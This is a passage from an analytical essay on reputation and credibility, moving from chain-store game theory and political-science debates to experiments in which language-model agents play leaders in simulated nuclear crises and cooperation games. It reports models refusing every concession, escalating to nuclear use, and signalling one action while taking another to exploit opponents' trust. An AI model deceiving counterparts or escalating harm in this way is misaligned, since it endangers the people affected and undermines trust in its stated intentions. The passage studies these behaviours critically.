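American officials reasoned the same way. President Truman defended the intervention in Korea by saying that doing nothing would invite aggression elsewhere. A 1965 Defense Department memo, discussed in Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo's *What American Credibility Myth?* (War on the Rocks), attributed 70% of the case for staying in Vietnam to America's reputation. If other governments ignore a country's record, most of that case disappears. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether governments do ignore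 it, and their dispute parallels the question of whether model agents give reputation too much weight.

### The chain-store paradox

The theory of a reputation for toughness comes from economics. Reinhard Selten (1978) imagined a chain store with shops in several towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open. If it does, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) gives general payoffs for this game, and the numbers below are one case.

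| | Competitor gets | Chain gets |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, chain shares | 0.5 | 0 |
| Competitor enters, chain fights | −0.5 | −1 |

When there is only one town, the chain wants to threaten a price war, but once the competitor has opened, the chain gets 0 by sharing the market and −1 by fighting. The competitor can work this out, so it enters.

Selten showed that the chain can't frighten off later competitors by fighting the first few if everyone knows the payoffs and reasons correctly, even though this seems the obvious strategy with twenty towns. The chain has nobody left to frighten in the last town, so it shares the market there, and working back from that, a price war in any earlier town achieves nothing. Players defect in every round of a thirty-round prisoner's dilemma for the same reason. Milgrom and Roberts (1981), in *Predation, Reputation,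 and Entry Deterrence*, point out that this result is strange because the next competitor still confidently expects the chain to share, even if it has fought every competitor so far.

### A small chance of a tough opponent

Kreps and Wilson, and Milgrom and Roberts, found the same solution. Selten's competitors are certain that the chain loses by fighting. A *tough* chain would rather fight than share the market, perhaps because its costs are low or its owner enjoys a fight. If competitors think there is, say, a 20% chance that the chain is tough, an ordinary chain can gain by acting tough.

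In an example with three towns and 100 chains, 20 of the chains are tough and 80 are ordinary, but competitors can't tell them apart. The reasoning again starts with the last town.

In the third town, only tough chains fight. The competitor gains 0.5 from sharing and loses 0.5 in a price war, so it stays out only if it thinks the chain is at least 50% likely to be tough.

In the second town, all 20 tough chains fight, and in equilibrium so do 20 of the 80 ordinary ones. Half the chains that fight are then tough, which makes entering and staying out equally good for the third competitor, and it stays out half the time. An ordinary chain that fights therefore has a one-half chance of earning 2, which is worth 1, the cost of the price war. If all 80 ordinary chains fought, the third competitor couldn't tell from a price war which chains were tough, so it would enter anyway and the ordinary chains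 would have wasted their money. If none of them fought, a price war would prove that a chain was tough, so every ordinary chain would want to start one.

In the first town, 60 of the 80 ordinary chains would fight because they have more left to protect. With the other 20, that makes 80 chains in 100 that would meet a competitor with a price war, so the competitor doesn't enter.

| Town | Ordinary chains that would fight | Chance of a price war | Competitor's expected gain from entering | What the competitor does |
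|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 80% | −0.3 | Stays out |
| Second | 25% | 40% | 0.1 | Enters |
| Third, if the chain fought in the second | 0% | 50% | 0 | Enters half the time |
| Third, if the chain shared in the second | 0% | 0% | 0.5 | Enters |

The incentive to fight fades because a price war is profitable only if it keeps out later competitors, and fewer of them remain as the series goes on. With four or more towns to go, every ordinary chain in this example would fight. If the series is long enough, even a tiny chance that the chain is tough deters early competitors. When that chance is one in a thousand and there are 100 towns, the first 91 competitors stay out.

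Milgrom and Roberts get a similar result by letting competitors suspect that the chain follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting. In their model, a reputation is worth more when the series is longer and when the firm cares more about later profits. They also find that as the suspicion approaches zero, price wars become extremely rare, but the fear of them still keeps competitors out. Researchers would therefore see few fights when a reputation works, much as they would see few bluffs if audience costs were large.

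In a second model, Kreps and Wilson give both sides private information. Each may then keep fighting in the hope that the other gives up first, even when both will almost certainly lose money in the short run. Accepting heavy losses for a reputation is therefore not necessarily a mistake.

### Two reasons to doubt it

Political scientists apply this theory to *resolve*, a government's willingness to accept the losses of war rather than back down. A resolved government corresponds to the tough chain, and a potential challenger to the competitor. The theory predicts that a government that backs down will face more challenges. Two well-known books argue that it won't, for different reasons.

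Jonathan Mercer argues in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that people tend to attribute a rival's behavior to circumstances when it backs down, because that is what they wanted, and to its character when it stands firm. They carry beliefs about its character into the next crisis, but not beliefs about circumstances that have since changed. Mercer concludes that a country can earn a reputation for resolve among its adversaries but not one for weakness, so a leader who fights to avoid looking weak is trying to prevent a reputation that wouldn't have formed.

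This conflicts with the chain-store model, where a single retreat permanently exposes the chain as ordinary. It also conflicts with correct reasoning about probabilities, because if standing firm would have raised my estimate of your resolve, backing down must lower it. Mercer claims that people don't reason this way.

In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press argues that leaders judge a threat by whether the other side has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to. He studied what Nazi leaders expected of their opponents in the 1930s and what American policymakers expected of the Soviet Union during the Cold War. He found no evidence that either group based its predictions on whether the other side had backed down before. Ted Hopf similarly found that Soviet leaders did not use American conduct in peripheral regions to predict how the United States would behave in Europe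 or East Asia.

Leaders do worry about their own reputations. In their study of crises, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found "massive evidence" that statesmen think others draw conclusions from their behavior, but little evidence that statesmen judge others this way. In 1975, soon after losing in Vietnam, the United States responded aggressively when Cambodia seized the container ship *Mayaguez*, partly to show that it was still resolved.

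If the skeptics are right, q in the formula for the value of a reputation is close to zero for a retreat, because seeing the retreat doesn't change how others judge later threats. Leaders who make sacrifices to avoid looking weak would then give up more than they gain.

### Looking before the crisis

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, argue that past behavior is one of the main ways to learn what a country's interests are, so skeptics such as Press are wrong to treat the two as rival explanations. A government that sees Britain give up one colony after another may conclude that Britain doesn't care much about colonies. Its officials will later write that British interests are weak, and may never mention the past behavior that led them to think so. Skeptics who look for such mentions can therefore miss the influence of past behavior.

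A state's past behaviour should have its main effect before a crisis, when other leaders decide whether to start one. Once a crisis begins, leaders have already taken the other side's record into account and are concentrating on new information, such as troop movements.

Their example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. The Argentine foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, believed that since withdrawing from Suez in 1956, Britain had made deals instead of using force, most recently over Rhodesia. The junta concluded that Britain wouldn't fight. It discussed Britain's record only before the invasion, so a historian who read only the documents from the crisis itself would find no direct sign that reputation played a part.

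Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested the idea using data on 2,332 military incidents between countries from 1816 to 2001, ranging from threats to wars. For each pair of countries in each year, they recorded whether one started a dispute with the other, and whether the target had recently yielded in a dispute without using force. They gave each such retreat full weight in the following year and a tenth less in each year after that, so that it no longer counted after ten years.

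Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a country that had yielded the year before was more than two and a half times as likely to face a challenge as one that hadn't yielded in ten years. Some countries get into more disputes, which gives them more chances both to yield and to be targets. After they adjusted for this, the country that had yielded was still more than twice as likely to face a challenge. Winning by force appeared to help, since a country with no such victory in ten years was 50% more likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before. That result is more fragile because it disappears without the adjustment for how active a country is.

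The finding about retreats counts against Mercer as well as Press, because it compares countries that yielded with countries that didn't. It doesn't prove that the retreat caused the later challenge, since a government may yield because its army is in disarray, and the same disarray may attract the next challenger. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo controlled for military and economic strength, and the association remained when they compared each pair of countries only with itself over time. That comparison rules out lasting differences between countries as the explanation, but not temporary weakness.

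*The Credibility Myth Revisited*, a blog post by a scholar whose work they had criticized, objects that the study doesn't measure reputation. This is partly right, because the data show what countries did and what happened to them next, but not what anyone believed in between. In War on the Rocks, the same critic accepted that a country's record probably influences its adversaries, but rejected the idea that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another.

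Even if the effect is entirely causal, a leader might still lose more by fighting for reputation than the reputation is worth. Suppose, for illustration, that a country normally has a 5% chance of facing a challenge in any year. If yielding doubles this to 10%, and the extra risk fades evenly over ten years, it adds up to 27.5%, or roughly one additional challenge for every four retreats. Leaving aside whatever is in dispute today, fighting for reputation is worthwhile only if the fight does less than about a quarter of the harm of a typical challenge. Many challenges are only threats or shows of force, so a war would rarely meet that condition. For a country that normally faces a challenge one year in four, the same doubling adds about 1.4 challenges per retreat, which makes the case for fighting much stronger.

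### What people infer from a record

Survey experiments can measure the beliefs that the historical data leave out. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, gave 1,804 Americans a story about a territorial dispute between countries A and B. Some read that A had stood firm in earlier disputes with B, and others read that it had backed down. The story also varied the balance of power, whether A had the same leader as before, and how much control that leader had over foreign policy.

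On average, people who read that A had stood firm put the chance that it would stand firm this time at 80%, while those who read that it had backed down put it at 35%. The gap was about the same whether A was stronger than B, weaker or equal. A second experiment used a detailed story about a US-Iran confrontation, adapted from a real war game. Iran's record moved the estimate from 32% to 66%.

These effects are very large, probably larger than any a real government would show. The respondents were members of the public who had just read a one-line summary of the record, whereas diplomats have to piece it together from events that people describe in different ways. Renshon and colleagues reply that leaders should reason more carefully than the public, and that the direction of the effect matters more than its exact size.

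The design also can't settle the argument with Mercer. Every respondent read that the country had either stood firm or backed down, so there was no control group that read nothing about its past. If people learned a great deal from firmness and nothing from retreat, as Mercer expects, the two groups would still give different answers.

### Students in the role of the chain store

The closest human comparison for experiments on model agents is a laboratory experiment. In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter (2011) paid students to play a version of the chain-store game. A *defender* faced either four or eight *entrants* in turn, and each entrant could see how the defender had responded to earlier ones. Entrants knew there was a one-third chance that the defender was a committed type, who earned more by fighting than by giving in. Other defenders earned 300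 points when an entrant stayed out, 160 when they gave in and 70 when they fought.

An ordinary defender therefore loses 90 points by fighting and gains 140 for each entrant it keeps out. According to the theory, ordinary defenders with eight entrants ahead of them should always fight the first three, so those three should never enter. With only four entrants, defenders have less to gain from deterrence, so they should fight less at the start and entrants should enter more often.

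The students didn't play like this. In both versions, most of the first entrants came in, and most ordinary defenders gave in to them. Defenders facing eight entrants were 24 percentage points less likely to fight the first one than defenders facing four. Towards the end, defenders made the opposite error. Those who hadn't yet given in kept fighting up to and including the second-to-last entrant, when only one was left to deter. To be worthwhile, that fight would have to raise the last entrant's chance of staying out by 64 percentage points.

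Each defender played the whole series four times, and practice reduced the first error. Defenders fought early entrants more often as the experiment went on, though by the end those in the longer game still gave in to the first entrant about half the time. Defenders didn't learn to stop fighting late in the series. Tingley and Walter suggest this was because a late fight loses few points, so players got little sign that they had made a mistake.

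Part of the explanation is that defenders differed. Nearly half never tried to build a reputation, while others fought almost every time. One student advised future players to "pick whatever option gives you 160 every time," which would be good advice if there were only one entrant. Another recommended always fighting until the last move. An experimenter who averaged over all players and rounds could have concluded that people value reputation about correctly, when many neglected it and others overweighted it.

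When other students played the game once, with no later entrants, ordinary defenders chose to fight only 8% of the time, so a taste for fighting can't fully explain the fighting in the repeated game. A reputation for fighting also benefited defenders. Those who fought in the first round earned less in that round but more afterwards, and entrants challenged them far less often than defenders who had given in.

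*Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) reports a companion experiment with eight entrants, in which defenders could send each entrant a private message saying whether they would fight. Later entrants never saw the message, so a defender lost nothing by bluffing. It should have made no difference, since ordinary and committed defenders both want to threaten. Yet only 38% of first entrants entered after a threat, compared with 83% when defenders couldn't send messages. The effect had mostly disappeared by the third round, when entrants could judge defenders by their past behavior.

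Defenders also became about 16 percentage points more likely to fight in the first round when they could make a threat beforehand. Some of this increase may come from experience, because they had already played the silent version five times, and defenders in the other experiment learned with practice to fight early. Experience is a weaker explanation for the fall in entry, because entrants in that other experiment changed little from one repetition to the next. At least some people therefore respond to a threat that has no penalty behind it, so a model agent that does the same isn't behaving in a way unique to machines.

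### What carries over

Most of the remaining disagreement is about how much a reputation formed in one dispute affects others. In the chain-store game, every town is alike, so whatever a competitor learns in one town applies in the next. Real disputes vary in who is involved and what is at stake.

| What is different next time | What happens to the effect of the record |
|---|---|
| Nothing: territory both times | Countries that yielded over territory are more than 15 times as likely to face a new territorial challenge (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo) |
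| The issue: something else first, then territory | Small increase that isn't statistically significant (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo) |
| The challenger | About a 60% higher chance of a challenge from countries that only watched, compared with more than 100% when the original opponent is included (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo) |
| The leader | No clear change in the historical data (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo); in the abstract survey, the effect falls from 51 to 28 points when leaders control foreign policy (Renshon and colleagues) |

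The territorial figure is so high partly because border disputes often recur between the same neighbors. The result for countries that only watched is better evidence for Schelling, since it means that a retreat changes how third parties behave. But the effect is weaker for them, and challengers learn little about how a country will act in a territorial dispute from its record in other kinds of dispute. The evidence therefore falls well short of supporting his strongest claim, that a retreat anywhere weakens a country everywhere.

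The two findings about leaders conflict less than they appear to. Renshon and colleagues found that replacing a leader matters less when that leader had little say over foreign policy. The historical data combine dictators who had full control over decisions with prime ministers who had less, so averaging over them could hide this difference.

Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that a leader's domestic decisions may affect their reputation abroad as much as past foreign policy does. Soviet officials, for example, were reportedly impressed when President Reagan fired striking air traffic controllers in 1981. This argument fits the chain-store model, in which an act matters because it reveals something lasting about the actor. Soviet officials may have learned more about Reagan from the firings than they would have from an earlier president's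 retreat over a distant country.

Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2020), reviewing recent books in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, see the field moving towards agreement that reputation matters, and towards a clearer account of when it does. They also object that scholars know little about the psychology of the people who judge a record, and that they have studied reputations for resolve at the expense of others. A reputation for honesty is one example. A government that concedes without having made a threat may look less resolved, but it hasn't broken its word, and its next threat may be more believable than one from a government just caught bluffing.

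## The case that model agents give reputation too much weight

Most of the evidence that language models put too much weight on not looking weak comes from one of the experiments in which they played national leaders in simulated crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in charge of two invented nuclear powers. No model made a concession in any of the 21 games, and the models often justified escalating by citing what allies and rivals would conclude if they backed down.

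A model that gives reputation too much weight would play like this. But so might a model that treated Payne's prompts as accurate, because several of them state that other countries are watching and will turn on a leader who looks weak.

### How the crisis game works

State Alpha has better technology and more than five times as many nuclear warheads, while State Beta has a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. The games lasted 329 turns in total. Nine could last up to 40 turns, and the other twelve had a deadline between turns 12 and 20, when the side with more territory won.

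Every turn has three phases. In the reflection phase, a model assesses the situation and how far it can trust the opponent's announcements. In the forecast phase, it predicts the opponent's next move. In the decision phase, it announces what it intends to do (its *signal*) and chooses an action, which can differ from the signal. Both models do this at the same time, and a program then works out the result.

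The models choose from 30 actions. Eight are concessions, from symbolic gestures of restraint to complete surrender. One returns all forces to where they were before the crisis, and the other 21 range from diplomatic protests through conventional war to a nuclear attack on the opponent's cities. Payne gives each action a value between −95 and 1,000 but shows the models only the descriptions. The side that takes the more escalatory action generally gains territory, and a lead of five points wins the game.

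Nuclear-level actions also have a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, in which the program moves the action up by one to three steps. Only the side that took the action knows that the change was accidental.

Each model can see the opponent's signals and actions from the last five turns, and serious betrayals stay on the record for longer. Payne's appendices are inconsistent about whether a signal arrives before the opponent acts. In the more detailed description, it arrives a turn late. If that is correct, a signal can't influence the opponent's action in the current turn, and it affects play only by adding to the record of whether a model does what it announces.

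### Nobody gives ground

The models chose about 650 actions. They returned their forces to the starting line 45 times and never picked any of the eight concessions. They sometimes used less force than on the turn before, but no model even chose to halt military activity and propose a ceasefire. In 95% of games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, and in 76% at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack.

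The models' written reasons often sound like Thomas Schelling's arguments about reputation. Claude, playing against itself, wrote that if it backed down "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve", and then began a campaign of nuclear strikes. In a game against GPT-5.2, Claude explained a threat against cities by writing that accepting its opponent's gains "would trigger cascade effects globally".

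Payne suggests two explanations for the missing concessions. Training may have taught the models how to escalate but not how to capitulate, or the models may treat any concession as a disaster for their reputation, however badly the war is going. Only the second would mean that they give reputation too much weight. An experiment could distinguish the two by letting a model concede in secret. Secrecy should make the model more willing to concede if the problem is reputation, but not if the problem is training. Payne's games have no secret condition, so they can't show whether the models would concede more in private than in public.

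Jacquelyn Schneider, who co-wrote a 2024 study of language models in wargames, told Politico that AI almost seems to understand escalation but not de-escalation, according to Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) traces this to the models' training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written on how to end a nuclear war or live with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, while officials' doubts tend to stay private.

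If Panda and Reddie are right, Payne's two readings may be hard to separate. A model that learned about nuclear crises from Schelling may also have learned his view that a retreat in one place weakens a country everywhere. It would then give reputation too much weight because it learned from writers who did.

The models' handling of accidents also suggests that they were trying to look tough. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts mentioned that models could explain them, but no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. Gemini planned to keep its gains by exploiting the impression that it was reckless. Still, an explanation might not have achieved much, since an opponent would know that any attacker could give the same explanation.

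### What the models announced and what they did

*Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a shorter account of the experiment, reports that the models "actively cultivate reputations, then exploit them". The evidence comes from comparing the models' signals with their actions and from the ratings they gave each other.

| | Claude | GPT-5.2 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
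| Action went further than signal | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action fell short of signal | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Opponents rated its signals highly credible | 51% | 52% | 21% |
| Opponents rated its resolve highly credible | 46% | 51% | 26% |

Claude matched its signals far more often when the stakes were low, which its overall figure doesn't show. When its action had a value below 200, which covers everything up to moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, it matched its signal 84% of the time. It exceeded its signal 70% of the time between 200 and 500, and 60% of the time above 500. Payne concludes that Claude deliberately built trust while little was at stake and used it up later.

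Claude did reason like this at least once. Before one large nuclear escalation, it wrote that its opponent probably expected more restraint because of Claude's earlier responses, and that escalating would exploit that mistake. But the percentages are weaker evidence of a strategy than they look.

Payne counts a signal and an action as matching if their values are within 50 points of each other, but actions are spaced further apart at the high end of the scale. A model that announces border incursions (50) and then launches deep strikes into the opponent's territory (90) therefore counts as matching. One that announces a tactical nuclear strike (450) and moves up a single step, to a nuclear attack on a base in the opponent's homeland (575), does not. Claude would therefore seem more honest at low levels even if it were equally careless at every level.

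Sorting the results by action also creates part of the pattern. Even if an agent's signals had nothing to do with its actions, its most extreme actions would usually exceed its signals and its mildest ones rarely would. Opponents have to predict actions from signals, so they would need to know how often Claude went further after signaling something modest.

Accidents may add to the effect. In a turn-by-turn record of one of GPT-5.2's games, Payne lists the action after an accident had raised it. If the percentages also use post-accident actions, accidents caused some of Claude's broken announcements.

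Payne also finds that opponents failed to adapt to Claude, although they could see its record and had noticed that something was wrong. GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude would "jump rungs when it suits them", but elsewhere it attributed the gaps to Claude being poor at predicting its own actions. Across all its games, GPT-5.2's forecasts of its opponents' moves were 43 points too low on average. So the models could describe an opponent's reputation fairly well and still make poor use of it when predicting the next move.

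Claude's record mainly shows that it cared little about a reputation for honesty. If it gave too much weight to any reputation, it was a reputation for resolve, which it was willing to protect by acting against what it had announced.

### GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint

GPT-5.2 is hard to describe as giving reputation too much weight. In open-ended games, it usually said it would show restraint and then did, and it lost all four of its games against the other models. Over the whole tournament, it also made 241 conditional threats, compared with Claude's 34, and often failed to carry them out. Claude called it a systematic bluffer and kept escalating. A model that overweighted its reputation would have carried out more of those threats or made fewer of them.

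Payne describes GPT-5.2 in these games as credible in the wrong way, because opponents believed in its restraint and felt safe attacking. As evidence, Payne cites the 51% of ratings that called its resolve highly credible, the highest share of the three models. But that figure combines open-ended games, where the share was 43%, slightly below Claude's 46%, with deadline games, where it was 67%. Opponents found GPT-5.2's resolve most believable once it had started using nuclear weapons. Opponents' written comments about GPT-5.2 and the outcomes of the games are better evidence that its restraint invited attack.

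GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a deadline. In one against Gemini, set to end on turn 20, GPT-5.2 made a nuclear threat on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional assault. Gemini then predicted another conventional offensive, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it said. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 instead launched several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into an all-out nuclear attack.

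Payne writes that GPT-5.2 "weaponized this reputation", but allows that this may not have been intentional. GPT-5.2 didn't lie about the strike, since on turn 19 it signaled exactly the action it chose, and only the accident took that action further. If signals do arrive a turn late, Gemini couldn't have seen this one in time. GPT-5.2 gave as its reasons that it was behind on territory with one turn left, so it probably didn't build its reputation to hide a strike, even though the reputation had that effect.

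The timing also suggests that GPT-5.2 wasn't fighting to build a reputation. In the chain-store game, an ordinary chain fights early and gives in at the end, but GPT-5.2 did the reverse. The average value of its actions was 78 in open-ended games and 200 in games with a deadline. In one final turn, its stated reason for using a nuclear weapon was that there was "no future turn to recover", and by then a reputation with the opponent is worth nothing. The deadline games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change, but the behavior fits an aim of avoiding defeat better than one of looking strong.

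Claude and Gemini changed much less. Claude's average action rose from 187 to 198, and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180. The case that agents overweight reputation therefore depends mostly on these two and their stated reasons.

### Where the concern for reputation came from

Some of those reasons are close to copies of the prompt.

| Payne's prompt | The model's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Other powers are "watching this confrontation as a definitive test" | Claude: other powers are "watching this confrontation as a test" |
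| "Backing down triggers a cascade of challenges globally" | Claude: accepting the opponent's gains "would trigger cascade effects globally" |
| Beta's leader "has staked reputation on challenging the established international order" | Gemini: "my reputation is built on challenging the established order" |

The prompt for the alliance scenario gives reputation the highest stakes. Three allies have said they will reconsider their security commitments if the leader backs down or appears weak, and four other countries are deciding which side to join. In the formula for the value of a reputation, these details put q, the chance that others learn of an act and respond to it, close to 1 and make the loss very large. A leader who believed the prompt should give up a lot to avoid looking weak, so standing firm may be a calibrated response to it.

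The program has only two players, so these allies don't exist and losing their respect has no effect. But the models had no way to know that, and it would be unfair to say they overweight reputation just because they believed what Payne told them.

The leaders' personalities also encourage a focus on reputation. Alpha's leader is "image-conscious" and worried about appearing weak, and credibility is the first concern listed. Beta's leader cares about prestige and personal legacy. Each side also reads an assessment of its opponent, and the one Beta reads describes Alpha's leader as obsessed with credibility and image.

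Payne considers a related objection, that Cold War details in the prompts led the models to imitate the Cold War. Payne replies that every model played both countries and kept its own style with each, and that the three styles were very different. This is a good reply about the differences between models, but something present in every game can still cause what the games have in common. Every leader's personality included a concern for image or prestige, and no leader ever conceded.

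The onlookers can't be the whole explanation, though. They appear in the scenarios about an alliance and about a rising power challenging a declining one. The prompts for three other scenarios (a race for minerals, a feared first strike and a fight for the regime's survival) don't mention anyone watching, and the models didn't concede in those either. Those prompts give other reasons to hold out. The loser of the race gets no minerals, the side that hesitates in the first-strike scenario "faces total annihilation", and a defeated regime can expect its leaders to be imprisoned or executed.

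### What a concession would have gained

The rules of the game gave the models little reason to concede. Territory depended on which side took the more escalatory action, so a model that conceded while its opponent kept fighting lost territory immediately, whether or not anyone was watching. Conceding saved some of its forces, but the game did not reward it for avoiding a war. In Tingley and Walter's chain-store experiment, by contrast, giving in paid more than fighting in the short run, and many students gave in.

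Escalation could gain territory even when it didn't make the opponent back down. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against the other models by escalating further than they did, and it would be odd to call that a mistake about the value of reputation. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, which would be good evidence of overweighting if the models had taken those actions only to build a reputation for resolve.

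In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute, without assigning them a goal. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. They found ways out of the crisis, and did so again after League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When that side instead got an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

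This is evidence against both of Payne's readings. If training had left models unable to de-escalate, or if they saw any retreat as catastrophic, the first two versions should have gone badly too. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they can't tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results. A model can also find a way out of a crisis without giving anything up.

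Other scenarios have also produced less extreme results. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay gave a model detailed scenarios, including a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, along with military doctrine and findings from human wargames. Nuclear use was usually limited, and most games ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining. Keay also had the model explicitly weigh escalation against restraint, which may partly explain the milder results.

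Models can also be aggressive when a reputation wouldn't help them. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had two agents choose each round between attacking and doing nothing, with payoffs ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. The prompts didn't mention onlookers or leaders' personalities. Any attack ended the game, so the victim couldn't retaliate later and the attacker couldn't profit from having shown resolve.

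Chupilkin ran 80 games with four models. At least one agent attacked in 65% of them, nearly always in the first round. When the agents knew that there would be exactly ten rounds, every game ended in an attack. When they could send each other public messages, the share of games with an attack fell to 42.5%. Many of the attackers' written reasons were about striking before the other side did. Fear of being attacked can evidently produce a lot of aggression without reputation being a factor, so the amount of escalation in Payne's games is weak evidence of how much the models valued their reputations.

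### Does mutual credibility speed up conflict?

Payne also concludes that two sides that find each other credible may escalate faster. This conclusion comes from the games in which a model played itself, one for each model.

| Players | How credible they found each other | First nuclear-level action | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
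| Gemini and Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

Only the Claude game fits the claim. The two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, but their game ran to the 40-turn limit, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The pair with low credibility reached the nuclear level first. The games also used different scenarios, so differences between the models may not fully explain the contrast between Claude and GPT-5.2.

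GPT-5.2's game is better evidence about how onlookers affect a model, because it used the alliance scenario, which has the most insistent warnings about looking weak. One copy slowly lost territory for 40 turns and still preferred to keep the risk of nuclear war low. It didn't concede, but it didn't escalate to impress its allies either. The prompt's warnings may encourage a model to fight for its reputation, but they don't force it to.

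A single game is also a poor guide to what a model usually does. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, individual questions about nuclear policy, repeating each question five times. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. In Payne's games, each choice changes the situation for the next, so a different answer early on could lead to a very different game.

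The models in that benchmark were also much less inclined to use nuclear weapons, choosing them in under 2% of escalation answers. They had no territory to win and no opponent taking territory from them. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike made three of the eight models, including GPT-5.2, choose nuclear threats or nuclear use more often. GPT-5.2's rate rose by about four percentage points.

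### Reducing escalation with a better prompt

If prompts can encourage escalation, they may also be able to reduce it. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested this in a version of a wargame that Rivera and colleagues published in 2024. In the game, the same model plays all eight countries, and each country chooses from 27 kinds of action every day for two weeks. Each action has a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter used a small model, Mistral-7B, and ran the game ten times with each prompt.

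| Addition to the prompt | Change in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Short summary of research on escalation | −8% |
| Write private thoughts on balancing goals against unwanted reactions | −28% |
| Write private thoughts on how to de-escalate | −57% |

None of these additions was longer than about 50 words. The one about de-escalation also made peaceful actions more common and eliminated nuclear attacks, which were already rare. Mistral-7B could evidently de-escalate but seldom did so unless something in the prompt suggested it. If Claude and Gemini are similar, their training left them able to back down, and Payne's first reading is too pessimistic. But they are much larger models with different training, and in Payne's games nobody asked them to consider de-escalation.

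The summary of research had the least effect, even though it included advice about how opponents might misread military signals. General knowledge about escalation seems to help less than having to think about how to avoid it. But asking for thoughts on de-escalation strongly hints at what the user wants, which weakens the experiment as evidence about motives. The model may have followed the hint without changing its view of what a retreat would do to its reputation. Deleting only the watching allies from Payne's alliance prompt would better test whether models escalate to impress an audience.

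## The case that model agents neglect reputation

In Payne's games, the prompts included warnings to leaders about what would happen if they looked weak, and the models kept fighting. In other experiments, agents could profit from a reputation for cooperating, but most did little to earn one. The main evidence comes from *CoopEval*, by Tewolde and colleagues.

### Strangers with a visible record

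The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash in two versions, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. Every prompt told the model to maximize its own total points.

Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the agents played three games with the same conflict between private and joint gain. In the public goods game, each of three players can put a point into a pot, which grows by half before they split it equally, so a contributor gets back only half of each point put in. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the seller with the lower price gets that price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money while a partner decides whether to share the returns.

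The table shows average earnings on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates fully. When partners change, the simple record shows what a partner did in the last three rounds. The fuller record also shows what that partner's earlier partners had done.

| Game | Played once | Same partner throughout | Changing partners, simple record | Changing partners, fuller record |
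|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Trust | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.072 | 0.587 | 0.321 | 0.227 |

Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times, but the order of the last three columns is the same in all four games, so that order probably isn't due to one particular set of payoffs.

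The fuller record should have helped agents recognize justified punishment, but it made things worse in every game.

The traveler's dilemma provides the strongest evidence against the view that these agents value reputation correctly. If both sellers name 5, a seller who undercuts to 4 gains 1 point now. If later partners respond by naming 2, that seller loses 3 points in each such round. With δ at 0.8 and a three-round record, protecting a good reputation is therefore worthwhile if q, the chance that later partners learn of the act and respond, is above 0.17. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, q has to be above 0.51. Agents therefore had the most to gain from a good reputation in the traveler's dilemma, yet the lower of the two prices there averaged about 2.1, barely above the minimum.

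### How agents used the records

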